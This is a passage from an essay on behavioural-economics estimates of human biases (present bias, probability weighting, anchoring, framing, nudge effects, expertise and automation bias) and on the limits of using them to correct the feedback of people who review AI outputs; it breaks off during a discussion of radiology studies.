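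There is also reason to expect the published values of b for work to be too high. In the Berkeley experiment, any one choice made in the second week had a 9% chance of being the one that counted, whereas a reviewer's decision to skip a check always takes effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. In the money studies that Imai and colleagues examined, b was also lower when the "immediate" payment came before the end of the session than when it came later that day.

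To see how much an error in b matters, suppose a reviewer is exactly indifferent about a 60-minute check. With δ at 1, the later benefit of the check must be worth 60/b minutes to the reviewer, which is 62 minutes if b is 0.974, 68 if it is 0.888 and 80 if it is 0.750. This range is much narrower than the one for λ, but it applies to a single choice. Skalse and Abate have proved that a wrong discount rate can cause large errors in reward inference in tasks with many steps. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer benefits from the check. If a paid rater skips checks because only the developer or the users would gain from them, the cause is not present bias, and no value of b will correct for it.

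### Ratings before and after the consequences

Delay also affects what overseers are asked to judge, because a person who rates advice immediately does not yet know how it will turn out. In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), people received shopping advice from one of two versions of a small language model, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that took some of the simulated consequences into account. Participants decided whether to buy, rated their satisfaction, and rated it again after considering information about the outcome. Satisfaction fell in hindsight with the first version but not detectably with the second, which also had clearly higher hindsight ratings.

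Converting that fall into a value of b would be a mistake, because the participants learned new facts between the two ratings. Their second rating may differ because they had lacked information, not because they had been impatient. Estimating b requires people to have the same information at both times, with only the date changing, as in the transcription experiment. A developer whose raters lack information needs to show them the consequences, because multiplying their immediate ratings by a constant will not supply what they are missing.

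### The probability weighting function

Prospect theory's account of rare events comes from people who read the odds. In the 1992 version, an outcome with probability p gets the decision weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Strictly, this is the weight for a gamble with one nonzero outcome. At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055, as if it were more than five times as likely, while a 99% chance gets only 0.91. Overweighting small probabilities could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance, since both pay out in improbable events. If γ is above 1, small probabilities are underweighted instead. At γ = 1.2, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.004.

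The value for losses is the relevant one for a reviewer who watches for rare failures. It gives a 1% risk a weight of 0.040. Taken at face value, it describes an overseer who worries too much about unlikely errors.

### Risks that people experience

Few reviewers read the odds, however. They form an impression from seeing one output after another. Psychologists imitate this with the sampling paradigm, in which people draw outcomes from each of two unlabelled boxes as often as they like, then make one choice that counts. The results can be the opposite of those found when people are told the odds. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people chose between losing 3 for sure and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was taken by 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who learned them by sampling, who behaved as if the rare large loss hardly mattered.

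Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, collected 80 data sets with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. On average, choices differed by 9.7 percentage points, in the expected direction, between learning from description and learning from experience. The gap was 13.4 points when defined by how often prospect theory predicts the choice correctly. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, but only 7.5 when both were risky, perhaps because rare events on both sides partly cancel. A reviewer who can either spend a known amount of effort checking an output or approve it unchecked is choosing between a safe option and a risky one.

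The gap in choices between a safe and a risky option was also larger for rarer events. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives an average gap of 13.3 points for probabilities of 5% or less. It also cites similar gaps in medical judgement and consumer choice, which make it less likely that the effect is limited to gambling with boxes.

### How much of the gap is sampling error

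The largest cause is that people stop sampling early and miss the rare event. With one safe and one risky option, the median participant drew 14 times in total. Across all choices where people decided when to stop, they failed to see at least one of the possible outcomes 36% of the time.

Small samples lead most people to underestimate how often rare events occur. If 1% of outputs contain a serious error, about 82% of reviewers who have each seen 20 outputs will have seen no serious errors. The other 18% will have seen an error rate of at least 5%. Averaged over many reviewers, the observed rate is correct, but a majority vote will reflect the experience of the reviewers who have seen no errors.

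Sampling error does not account for the whole gap. Some experimenters tried to reduce or remove this error by requiring 100 draws, by fixing the sequence so that the observed frequencies matched the true probabilities, or by describing to one group exactly what another had drawn. The average gap in these studies was still 14.8 points, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. The difference between this average and the 20 points above does not measure the share due to sampling error, because the studies used different problems and some of the methods had side effects. Requiring 100 draws, for example, takes away people's control over when to stop, and Wulff and colleagues found that recent outcomes have extra influence only when people keep that control.

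They also had a cleaner test, using 3,681 choices in which the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities. A gap remained, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately. So sampling error is the main cause, but nobody can yet reliably estimate what percentage of the gap it explains.

The cause of the rest is disputed. If people gave too little weight to the rare events they had seen, a weighting function fitted to their choices should have a γ above 1. Wulff and colleagues list 12 analyses that found underweighting, 14 that found overweighting, and a few with intermediate or unclear results. Two teams using different formulas reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016), in *The reversed description-experience gap*, controlled for sampling biases in two reanalyses and three new experiments,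 and found the gap reversed. In the new experiments, people overweighted rare events more when they had experienced them than when they had read about them.

These results can be reconciled. *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the original gap was a difference in choices, which does not require underweighting in a fitted function. A person can overreact to every rare event in the sample and still neglect rare events overall, because the sample usually contains too few of them. Researchers have therefore established fairly well how often people's choices neglect the rare event, but not the value of γ for experienced risks. Published values fall on both sides of 1, so a developer who wants the parameter would have to choose among them.

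### A reviewer who sees mostly acceptable outputs

Whether we assume that an overseer overweights or underweights rare events changes what an AI infers about the overseer's values. Suppose 1% of outputs contain an error that takes C minutes to repair, checking an output takes 5 minutes, and a check always finds the error. The AI tries to infer C from a reviewer who approves everything unchecked. Checking and repair both lose time, so λ cancels, and we can ignore the delay. The reviewer approves without checking whenever w × C is less than 5, where w is the weight the reviewer gives to the 1% chance of an error.

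If the AI uses the 1% without adjustment, it concludes that a repair takes the reviewer less than 500 minutes. If it corrects for the published overweighting, with a w of 0.040, the limit falls to about 126 minutes. But if the reviewer has seen few errors and acts as if w were 0.004, the true limit is about 1,250 minutes, and the correction has made the AI's estimate worse. If the reviewer has never met an error and gives the possibility no weight, the AI can't infer anything about C from the approvals.

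The mistake would make the AI less careful, since it would treat serious errors as minor. A developer cannot avoid it just by assuming that every reviewer underweights rare errors. A reviewer who happens to find one error in the first 20 outputs has seen an error rate of 5%, and may well be too cautious for a while. Two reviewers with the same psychology and the same task can err in opposite directions because of what they have seen, so a record of the outputs each has reviewed may be more useful than a better estimate of γ.

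Reviewers may get worse feedback than participants in these experiments, who saw the true outcome of every draw. An error that a reviewer misses looks like another acceptable output. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who learned the right answer after each question could adjust their reliance on an AI's advice within a few rounds. But the paper notes that outside the laboratory, such feedback may arrive late, reflect many other causes or never come.

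In the experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people neglected a rare outcome less when it was also one of the most extreme they had seen, but the effect of rarity was considerably larger. A reviewer who has seen one catastrophic failure may therefore remember it better than a minor one, but this does not help the many reviewers who have never seen a catastrophic failure.

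## Anchoring, framing and nudges in large replication projects

Psychologists have estimated λ, b and γ many times, but for most other biases, including anchoring and framing, they have published only effect sizes. Overseers can hardly avoid these two biases. When a reviewer checks an AI system's cost estimate, anchoring may pull the reviewer's own estimate towards it. Framing leads people to choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words, and the AI usually writes the descriptions that an overseer reads. Since 2013, large groups of laboratories have repeated the classic experiments on both biases, so researchers now know their effect sizes better than those of most other biases. A developer might hope to turn these effect sizes into bias parameters.

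### The original tasks

In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate 15 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest. Participants first said whether each quantity was more or less than a number that was clearly too high or clearly too low, then gave their own estimate and said how confident they were. They gave higher estimates after the high number than after the low one.

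The best-known framing task is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. In one version, programme A saves 200 people, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people die under A, while under B there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The programmes are identical in the two versions, but most people choose the certain outcome in the first and the gamble in the second.

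Prospect theory explains this by a change of reference point. People count lives saved in the first version and lives lost in the second. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, and leaving decision weights aside, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106 and the gamble is worth 93, so A is better. Losing 400 for certain is worth −195λ and the gamble is worth −186λ, so B is better. Because λ multiplies both values, as in any choice between pure losses, it doesn't affect which option is better, and the disease problem is evidence about curvature and the reference point but not about λ.

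### The Many Labs projects

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) reported the first Many Labs project in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They gave the same computer session to 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them from the United States. Ten of the 13 effects tested replicated consistently. The anchoring part used four of the original 15 quantities. The session also included a task on sunk costs, which are money or effort that a person has spent and cannot recover. Participants imagined having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day and rated how likely they were to go if they had paid for the ticket or if it had been free.

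In the table, d is the effect size in standard deviations of the answers. The last column gives I², the percentage of the variation between sites that sampling error does not explain.

| Task | Original d | Replicated d | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: babies born per day in the US | 0.93 | 2.42 | 40% |
| Anchoring: height of Mount Everest | 0.93 | 2.23 | 75% |
| Anchoring: population of Chicago | 0.93 | 1.79 | 91% |
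| Anchoring: distance from San Francisco to New York | 0.93 | 1.17 | 64% |
| Disease problem | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Sunk costs | 0.23 | 0.27 | 9% |

The original anchoring figure averages all 15 questions from an experiment with a different design, so the apparent growth in the effect means little. The disease problem allows a fairer comparison, and its effect fell by almost half. The sunk cost effect was small in both studies, and the original sample was too small to rule out an effect of zero.

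Because I² depends on sample size, a standard deviation is easier to interpret. The published confidence intervals imply that results for the disease problem and the sunk cost task had a standard deviation of about 0.2 between sites, which is what chance alone produces with around 100 people per site. The figure is almost 0.5 for Chicago and about 0.75 for Everest. Klein and colleagues suggest that people in some samples knew more about these quantities than people in others, which is plausible, since one of the universities was in Chicago. None of the effects differed much between American and foreign samples, or between online and laboratory samples.

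The replication also changed the anchoring task by presenting the number as a fact. Participants read, for instance, that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, or that it is less than 6,000 miles away. Someone with no idea of the distance has good reason to use such a hint, so part of the measured effect may not be a bias. Similarly, a reviewer who moves towards an AI's estimate because the AI is often right may not be making an error.

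We cannot estimate how many published biases are real from ten successes out of 13. As Yarkoni (2013) pointed out in *What we can and can't learn from the Many Labs Replication Project*, the organisers chose several of the effects because they had already replicated repeatedly. If anchoring had failed to replicate, psychologists would probably have blamed the method.

The second project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), tested 28 findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 findings gave a significant result in the original direction, and the median effect size (d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

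One of the 15 was another framing task, in which participants imagine buying a cheap item and an expensive one. They learn that a branch of the shop 20 minutes away sells one of the two for $5 less. In 1981, 68% of people said they would make the trip to save $5 on a $15 item, but only 29% would do so to save the same $5 on a $125 item. In the replication, which updated the goods and prices, the shares were 49% and 32%. The effect size fell from 1.08 to 0.40, and again results varied between sites barely more than chance would predict.

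An anchoring effect in the same project did not replicate. In the original experiment, people predicted that the United States would account for a larger share of a new phone's sales when the phone was called the P97 than when it was called the P17. The effect size fell from 0.30 to 0.04 in the replication, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants had no reason to connect a product name with a sales figure, whereas the number in the 2014 task was about the quantity being estimated. So the effect of a number on people's estimates ranged from almost nothing to more than two standard deviations, depending on how they came across it. Reading an AI's own estimate is more like the 2014 task for a reviewer, but an AI's answer also contains many numbers unrelated to the question.

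One result reversed in replication. In a 1993 experiment, people decided a custody case between an average parent and one with both very good and very bad qualities. Most picked the second parent, both when asked who should be awarded custody (64%) and when asked who should be denied it (55%). The explanation was that people look for good features when they choose and bad ones when they reject. Such an effect would matter in AI training, where a rater can either pick the better answer or discard the worse one. But in the replication the shares were 45.5% and 47.6%, a small effect in the opposite direction. A developer who had corrected for the published effect would have made the ratings slightly worse.

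In both projects, effect sizes varied greatly from one effect to another but very little between samples. This supports using the estimates for raters who do the same task as the participants. But every site used the same materials apart from translations and small local changes, so the projects could not measure how much an effect changes when the task does. A developer who applies a result from the disease problem to code review changes the task, the stakes and the people at once.

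### The 1979 questions in 19 countries

Prospect theory began with questions that Kahneman and Tversky put to students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, with between 64 and 141 people per question. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They changed only the amounts of money, to match current local values.

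Each of the 17 questions offers two options, and in 1979 participants showed no clear preference on one of them. In the pooled data, 15 of the other 16 replicated. When each country was analysed separately, 247 of 304 tests (81%) gave a significant result in the original direction. This rate ranged from 69% to 94% across countries and from 15% to 100% across questions, so the results again depended more on the question than on the country. Most effects (77%) were smaller than in 1979. On every question, results varied between countries by more than sampling error would explain.

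Much of the evidence for prospect theory comes from contrasts between people's answers to two questions. For example, most people in 1979 preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. This reversal is called the reflection effect. In the new data, 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated, ten of them in every country. The other three all involved the reflection effect, which appeared in 73% of tests. One of these three failed to replicate overall and did so in only 16% of countries. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that people were almost evenly split between its options for both gains and losses, so there was no preference to reverse.

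About a quarter of the participants were paid, as are most people who rate AI answers. Paid participants leaned against prospect theory's prediction on three of the questions, while all 13 contrasts replicated among unpaid participants. Payment may not be the cause, because the proportion of paid participants also differed between countries, but the result is a reason for caution when applying the theory to paid raters. Knowing about loss aversion changed people's choices very little, so teaching raters about it may not remove its effects.

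The project was successful, but it provides little information about the values of prospect theory's parameters. Ruggeri and colleagues tested which option people preferred, and a preference for one option is compatible with a wide range of exponents and decision weights. In the example above, if people take the probabilities at face value, any exponent below about 0.78 makes the sure gain of 3,000 better. If they overweight certainty, higher exponents do too.

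### Publication bias and the effects of nudges

Publication bias is the selective reporting of studies based on their results, usually favouring statistically significant ones. Suppose the true d of a cognitive bias is 0.1 and many researchers test it with 50 people in each of two groups. Only estimates above about 0.39 would be significant. If journals publish only these, the average published d is about 0.48, almost five times the true value. Pooling more of the published studies would make this average more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.1.

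Nudges are the main attempt to put research on biases to practical use, so they are a good place to look for this problem. A nudge changes how people see a choice, for instance through a default or a reminder, without forbidding any option or changing what it costs. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43. They noticed moderate publication bias but did not correct most of their analyses for it.

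Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) did so in a reply titled *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined two kinds of statistical model. One estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others, and the other uses the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The more precise estimates in the last column come from an analysis with only one result per study.

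| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title is stronger than the results in the table justify. The data favour an average effect of zero for information and assistance. For all nudges combined, the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect, and the last column gives weak evidence that there is one. According to the letter, some nudges might still work even if the average effect is zero.

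Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) objected to both the original average and the corrected one in *Meaningless Means #1*, on their blog Data Colada. They looked up the largest and smallest effects on food choices. The largest (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta on days when it served bigger portions. The smallest (d = −0.24) came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section, which made people less likely to order them, as the experimenters had expected. The average of these two numbers would be a poor prediction of a new menu's effect. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder*, on Bayesian Spectacles, that heterogeneity was an important issue.

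The size of that heterogeneity matters more to a developer than the average effect. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the model behind the corrected average of 0.04 implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between the true effects of different nudges. If the true effects are normally distributed, 95% of nudges have a d between about −0.55 and 0.63. A developer who adds a default or a reminder to a review tool could not be sure from these numbers alone whether its effect would be positive or negative.

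The assumption that effects are normally distributed is doubtful. Of the published effects, 91% are positive, so the distribution could be symmetric around zero only if many negative results went unpublished. The same data would appear if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and little went unpublished. Replication Index shows that the published results cannot settle which explanation is true. This objection weakens the claim that nudges do nothing on average, but it doesn't support using 0.43 for any particular nudge.

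A comparison with unpublished trials avoids some of this uncertainty. *RCTs to Scale*, by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), covers all 126 trials, with 23 million people, run by two large American nudge units, which are teams that test nudges for government agencies. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Both averages were positive, but a prediction based on the journal trials would have been about six times the average effect in the nudge units' trials.

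More recent work points the same way, though its result depends on the method. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates of attempts to change household and individual behaviour without payments or rules. The average effect was a d of 0.09 in the desired direction before correction for bias and zero after it. But when they left out the models that treat larger effects in small studies as a sign of bias, the data no longer favoured either an effect or no effect. Small studies can have larger effects for other reasons, such as researchers running the intervention more carefully.

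Some effects do not replicate in any form. Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just done one demanding task do worse on the next. It could matter for raters who work long shifts. Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests in 2010 and found an average d of 0.62. In 2016, a project in which 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with one agreed procedure found 0.04. A later project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, led by Kathleen Vohs, who had long worked on the effect, found 0.06. Raters may well get tired over a working day, but the published 0.62 can't be used to estimate how much worse their judgements become.

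### Why surviving effects still differ in size

Publication bias explains why replications find smaller effects than the original studies, but not why real effects differ between groups. Omitted moderators, properties of people or settings that change an effect but that researchers did not measure, explain part of this variation. In *Exposing omitted moderators*, Antonia Krefeld-Schwalb, Eli Sugerman and Eric Johnson (2024) tested several standard effects on more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and one in-person panel. Effects differed substantially between panels. Attentiveness, reasoning ability, acquired knowledge and experience helped explain the differences, strengthening some effects and weakening others.

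Attention is the easiest of these to quantify. People who click without reading cannot react to a question's wording, so if they make up 30% of a sample, a d of about 0.86 among the other 70% will appear as roughly 0.60 in the full sample. A developer who uses the 0.60 will correct too little for careful raters and too much for careless ones.

But inattention does not explain every smaller effect. In the discount task, random clicking would have moved both shares towards 50%. If it had shrunk the original gap from 39 points to 17, the shares would have been about 58% and 41%, but they were 49% and 32%. Almost all of the change came from the cheap item, because far fewer people were willing to make the trip for it than in 1981.

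Prior knowledge of a problem can also change the size of an effect. Klein and colleagues included two pairs of moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked participants whether they had seen such problems before. For the first pair, d was 1.47 among newcomers and 1.20 among people who knew the problem. For the second, it was 0.27 and 0.24, which is no real difference. A developer therefore cannot assume that experience reduces an effect by a fixed proportion, even within one kind of task. Professional knowledge does not remove anchoring either, since experimenters have also found it in judges.

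These results seem to contradict the Many Labs finding that samples hardly matter. Part of the explanation is that a site with 100 participants measures d only to within about ±0.4, so modest differences between sites are hard to detect when the effect is small. Both projects found most of their heterogeneity among the large effects. The samples were also fairly similar in age, with an average of about 23 in the second project, and a pool of professional reviewers would differ from those participants more than student groups differ from each other.

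### From a replicated effect to a number in a human model

On replication alone, the disease problem is the best candidate for a usable bias. Its d of 0.60 was practically the same at 36 sites. With choices evenly split overall, this corresponds to about 64% of people choosing the certain programme in one version and 36% in the other. In the Boltzmann model, the change of wording has to shift the product of β and the difference in felt value by about 1.2. The difference in felt value therefore changes by 12 units if β is 0.1 and by 118 if β is 0.01. The experiment measures only the product, so a developer would still need to know how consistent the raters are and what a unit of value means in their task.

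The problem is worse for anchoring, although the evidence for its direction could hardly be better, with a significant effect on all four questions at every site. A simple human model treats a person's answer as a weighted average:

answer = a × anchor + (1 − a) × own estimate

Here a is the bias parameter, and 0 means no anchoring. If one group sees a high anchor H and another a low anchor L, and people's own estimates have a standard deviation of σ, the effect size is

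d = a(H − L) / ((1 − a)σ).

Suppose reviewers estimate how long a software change will take after seeing an anchor of either 20 or 100 hours. Novices have an a of 0.3, and their own estimates have a standard deviation of 40 hours. Experts have an a of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10 hours. The effect size is about 0.9 in both groups, although the novices' bias is three times as strong. The experts' estimates vary less, so a smaller shift in hours is about as large in standard deviations.

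The pasta study is a real example of this. Replication Index traces the study's d of 3.08 to the fact that everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, which left very little spread in the answers. When the outcome was total calories in the meal, the same change in portion size gave a d of about 0.80.

To work out a reviewer's own estimate, a developer needs to know a, the weight of the AI's figure in the reviewer's answer. Suppose the AI's draft gives 20 hours and the reviewer changes it to 48. The reviewer's own estimate was 60 hours if a is 0.3, but about 51 if a is 0.1. The developer can't determine which is right from the original effect size for anchoring or from any of the replicated ones. The developer can measure a by randomly assigning reviewers of the same task to see different figures, then dividing the difference between their average answers by the difference between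 the figures.

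## Traders, judges and radiologists compared with lay people

Researchers have estimated most bias parameters with students, online workers or members of the public. The people who check an AI system's diagnoses, contracts or code will often be professionals with years of practice. If practice removes a bias, a developer who corrects an expert's judgements using a parameter estimated from students introduces a new error. Survey results conflict on whether experience reduces loss aversion. Mrkva and colleagues found less of it among experienced people, but a rerun of their tasks did not reproduce such differences. Results from experiments with professionals also conflict, but they suggest some reasons why.

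### Sports-card traders and the endowment effect

The clearest case of experience reducing a bias is the endowment effect. In the usual test, the experimenter gives each participant one of two goods at random, such as a mug or a chocolate bar, and then offers a swap. About half should accept, whichever good is more popular, because about half will have received the one they like less. In Jack Knetsch's 1989 version, 89% of people who got the mug kept it, as did 90% of those who got the chocolate bar.

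The economist John List ran this test in markets for sports cards and memorabilia. In an experiment he published in 2003, traders who made at least six trades a month showed no significant endowment effect. He reported similar results from nearly 500 people in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (2004). Inexperienced consumers behaved roughly as prospect theory predicts, while very experienced ones mostly treated a good the same whether or not they owned it. One of these tests used mugs and chocolate bars, so experience with cards seems to have carried over to quite different goods.

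But frequent traders may be people who never had the bias. To rule this out, List assigned experience at random in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011). At a card show near Chicago, he recruited 60 people who normally made no trades. Half received about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, and a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made. List ran the swap test three times over six months, with new goods each time, and all but three people took part in every round.

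| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10.0% | 34.5% | 55.2% |
| Not encouraged | 13.3% | 10.7% | 20.7% |

This is good evidence that experience can cause the change, but List points out that the samples were small (the February figures come from 29 people in each group) and that people he had rewarded for trading may have thought he wanted them to swap.

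It is less clear what the traders learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, suspected that people avoid swaps because trading itself feels risky, even when they know what both goods are worth. If so, people learn slowly in a free market, since those who are reluctant avoid the trades that would show them there was little to fear. Engelmann and Hollard had 74 participants in Martinique, mostly economics students, trade everyday goods for three rounds. In some sessions trade was voluntary. In others, anyone who still had their original type of good at the end of a round lost it. Afterwards the experimenters offered each person a swap of new goods. The average swap rate was 32% after voluntary trade and 46% after forced trade. The difference was only marginally significant, and participants may have taken forced trade as a hint about what the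 experimenters wanted. Still, three rounds of forced trade apparently did more to reduce reluctance to swap than many months of ordinary trading.

List also suggests turning such results into a correction. In an earlier study, inexperienced people asked about $17 more to sell a good than experienced people did, but offered only $2 to $4 less to buy it. Their buying price was therefore closer to the experienced traders' valuation, and List proposes the estimate

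true value = (17 × buying price + 3 × selling price) / 20.

If someone would pay $10 for a good and sell it for $30, the formula gives a value of $13. A developer who divides by a published λ similarly uses a number from one group to correct another group's judgments. The formula also makes the normative assumption that experienced traders value goods correctly. List says that much more research is needed before anyone adopts this approach, and the weights come from a single study of one market. A smaller endowment effect also does not show that λ has fallen to 1, because the two are almost unrelated in some samples.

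### Futures traders and repeated bets

A loss-averse person who checks results often may refuse a series of bets that would seem attractive as a package, in which wins offset losses. Economists call this myopic loss aversion. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2002) expected professionals to show much less of it than students. They recruited 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, including some clerks and other floor staff, and 64 undergraduates at the University of Maryland.

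In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units and could bet any part of them. The bet had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it, so on average it gained a sixth of the stake. Some participants placed a bet and saw its result each round. Others set one bet for three rounds and saw only the combined result. A unit was worth one cent to students and four cents to traders, to allow for traders' higher earnings.

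| Average bet, out of 100 | One round at a time | Three rounds at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45 | 75 |
| Students | 51 | 62.5 |

Seeing fewer results raised the traders' bets by about 30 units and the students' by about 12. When the traders later bet their own winnings, they again bet more in blocks of three rounds (around 60% of their winnings) than one round at a time (less than 40%). *Myopic Loss Aversion*, a summary of a later field experiment, also reports the bias in professional traders.

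The bets do not support the conclusion that λ is higher for traders than for students. With linear values and no probability weighting, a single bet is attractive to anyone with a λ below 1.25. The package of three is attractive to anyone with a λ below 1.56, because one win makes up for two losses. A higher λ would make people bet less in both versions, yet the traders bet significantly more than the students in blocks of three. On this simple model, the pattern means that more of the traders than of the students had a λ between 1.25 and 1.56. A developer who raised λ for professionals because they showed "more loss aversion" would predict their bets on the package less accurately than before.

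### Judges and random numbers

Anchoring is a harder test of expertise because experimenters can use numbers that a competent professional should ignore. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested lawyers with such numbers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Englich describes two of the experiments in *Blind or Biased?* (2006). In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

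Some participants may not have believed the statement, so in another experiment junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give the same two numbers. Although 79% of these lawyers said that the demand was irrelevant to their decision, it influenced their sentences. Across this group's studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their decisions. Englich cites similar findings from other professions, including Northcraft and Neale's 1987 study of estate agents' valuations.

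One of the experiments allows a rough estimate of a, the weight of the anchor in a person's answer. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer after a demand of 34 months than after one of 12 months. The demand came from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Dividing 8 by the 22 months between the demands gives an a of about 0.36. Developers want this kind of number, and this one comes from experts doing their own job. But it is based on one case file, and the average may describe few of the individual judges. In *Combined anchoring* (2021), an experiment with 475 German law students, sentences moved with the recommendations of both the prosecution and the defence. The explanation that best fitted the data was that each recommendation influenced different people.

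These studies compare experienced lawyers with less experienced ones, and rarely with lay people. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, most of whom played jurors. The average effect size was 0.58 in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 in studies that compared a high anchor with a low one. The second figure is close to the 0.825 that *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* gives for high and low anchors across all topics, so legal subject matter does not seem to reduce the effect.

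Bystranowski and colleagues predicted smaller anchoring effects among professionals, because professionals know similar cases and are trained to set irrelevant facts aside. They found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise makes a difference, along with signs of publication bias. An earlier meta-analysis of negotiations found smaller effects among professional negotiators, but the difference was not significant. Anchoring therefore shifts legal experts' judgments in the same direction as lay people's, but the evidence on the size of the effect is too weak to justify either keeping a lay estimate or reducing it by a fixed amount.

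### Radiologists and a misleading AI

Radiologists who read scans with AI assistance already do something close to AI oversight. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists for automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which gave readers a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the 11 inexperienced readers had an average of five months' practice with mammograms.

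The table's first two columns of figures are published results. The other two come from a simple model in which a human reader copies the AI in a share c of cases and otherwise gives an independent answer that is correct with probability q. Accuracy is then c + (1 − c)q when the AI is right and (1 − c)q when it is wrong, so c is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied share copied (c) | Implied accuracy otherwise (q) |
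|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a developer who tested reviewers only on correct outputs would hardly notice the difference between them. On the experimenters' measure of how far reviewers followed suggestions that were too high, the least experienced group averaged 4.0, the middle group 2.4 and the most experienced group 1.2.

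The implied values of c and q are reliable only if, as the model assumes, the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others and readers copied right and wrong suggestions equally often. Even so, they show why c is not simply the size of an error. The AI was right on 70% of the 40 test images, so an inexperienced reader with an independent accuracy of 49% would have done better to copy it every time, whereas a very experienced reader had nothing to gain from copying. Some trust was also reasonable because all the readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A developer who treats all copying as bias would overcorrect, especially for novices.

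*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers the experiment well designed but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. If errors are much rarer in a real system, reviewers have fewer chances to become suspicious. The review also raises the concern that generative models could worsen automation bias, because their fluent, confident language can suggest more certainty than their answers deserve. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

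Later work on brain scans found a sharper difference between novices and experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans both with and without AI markings, some of which were false alarms. The table shows how many of each group's 30 ratings of the scans with false alarms were "unremarkable".

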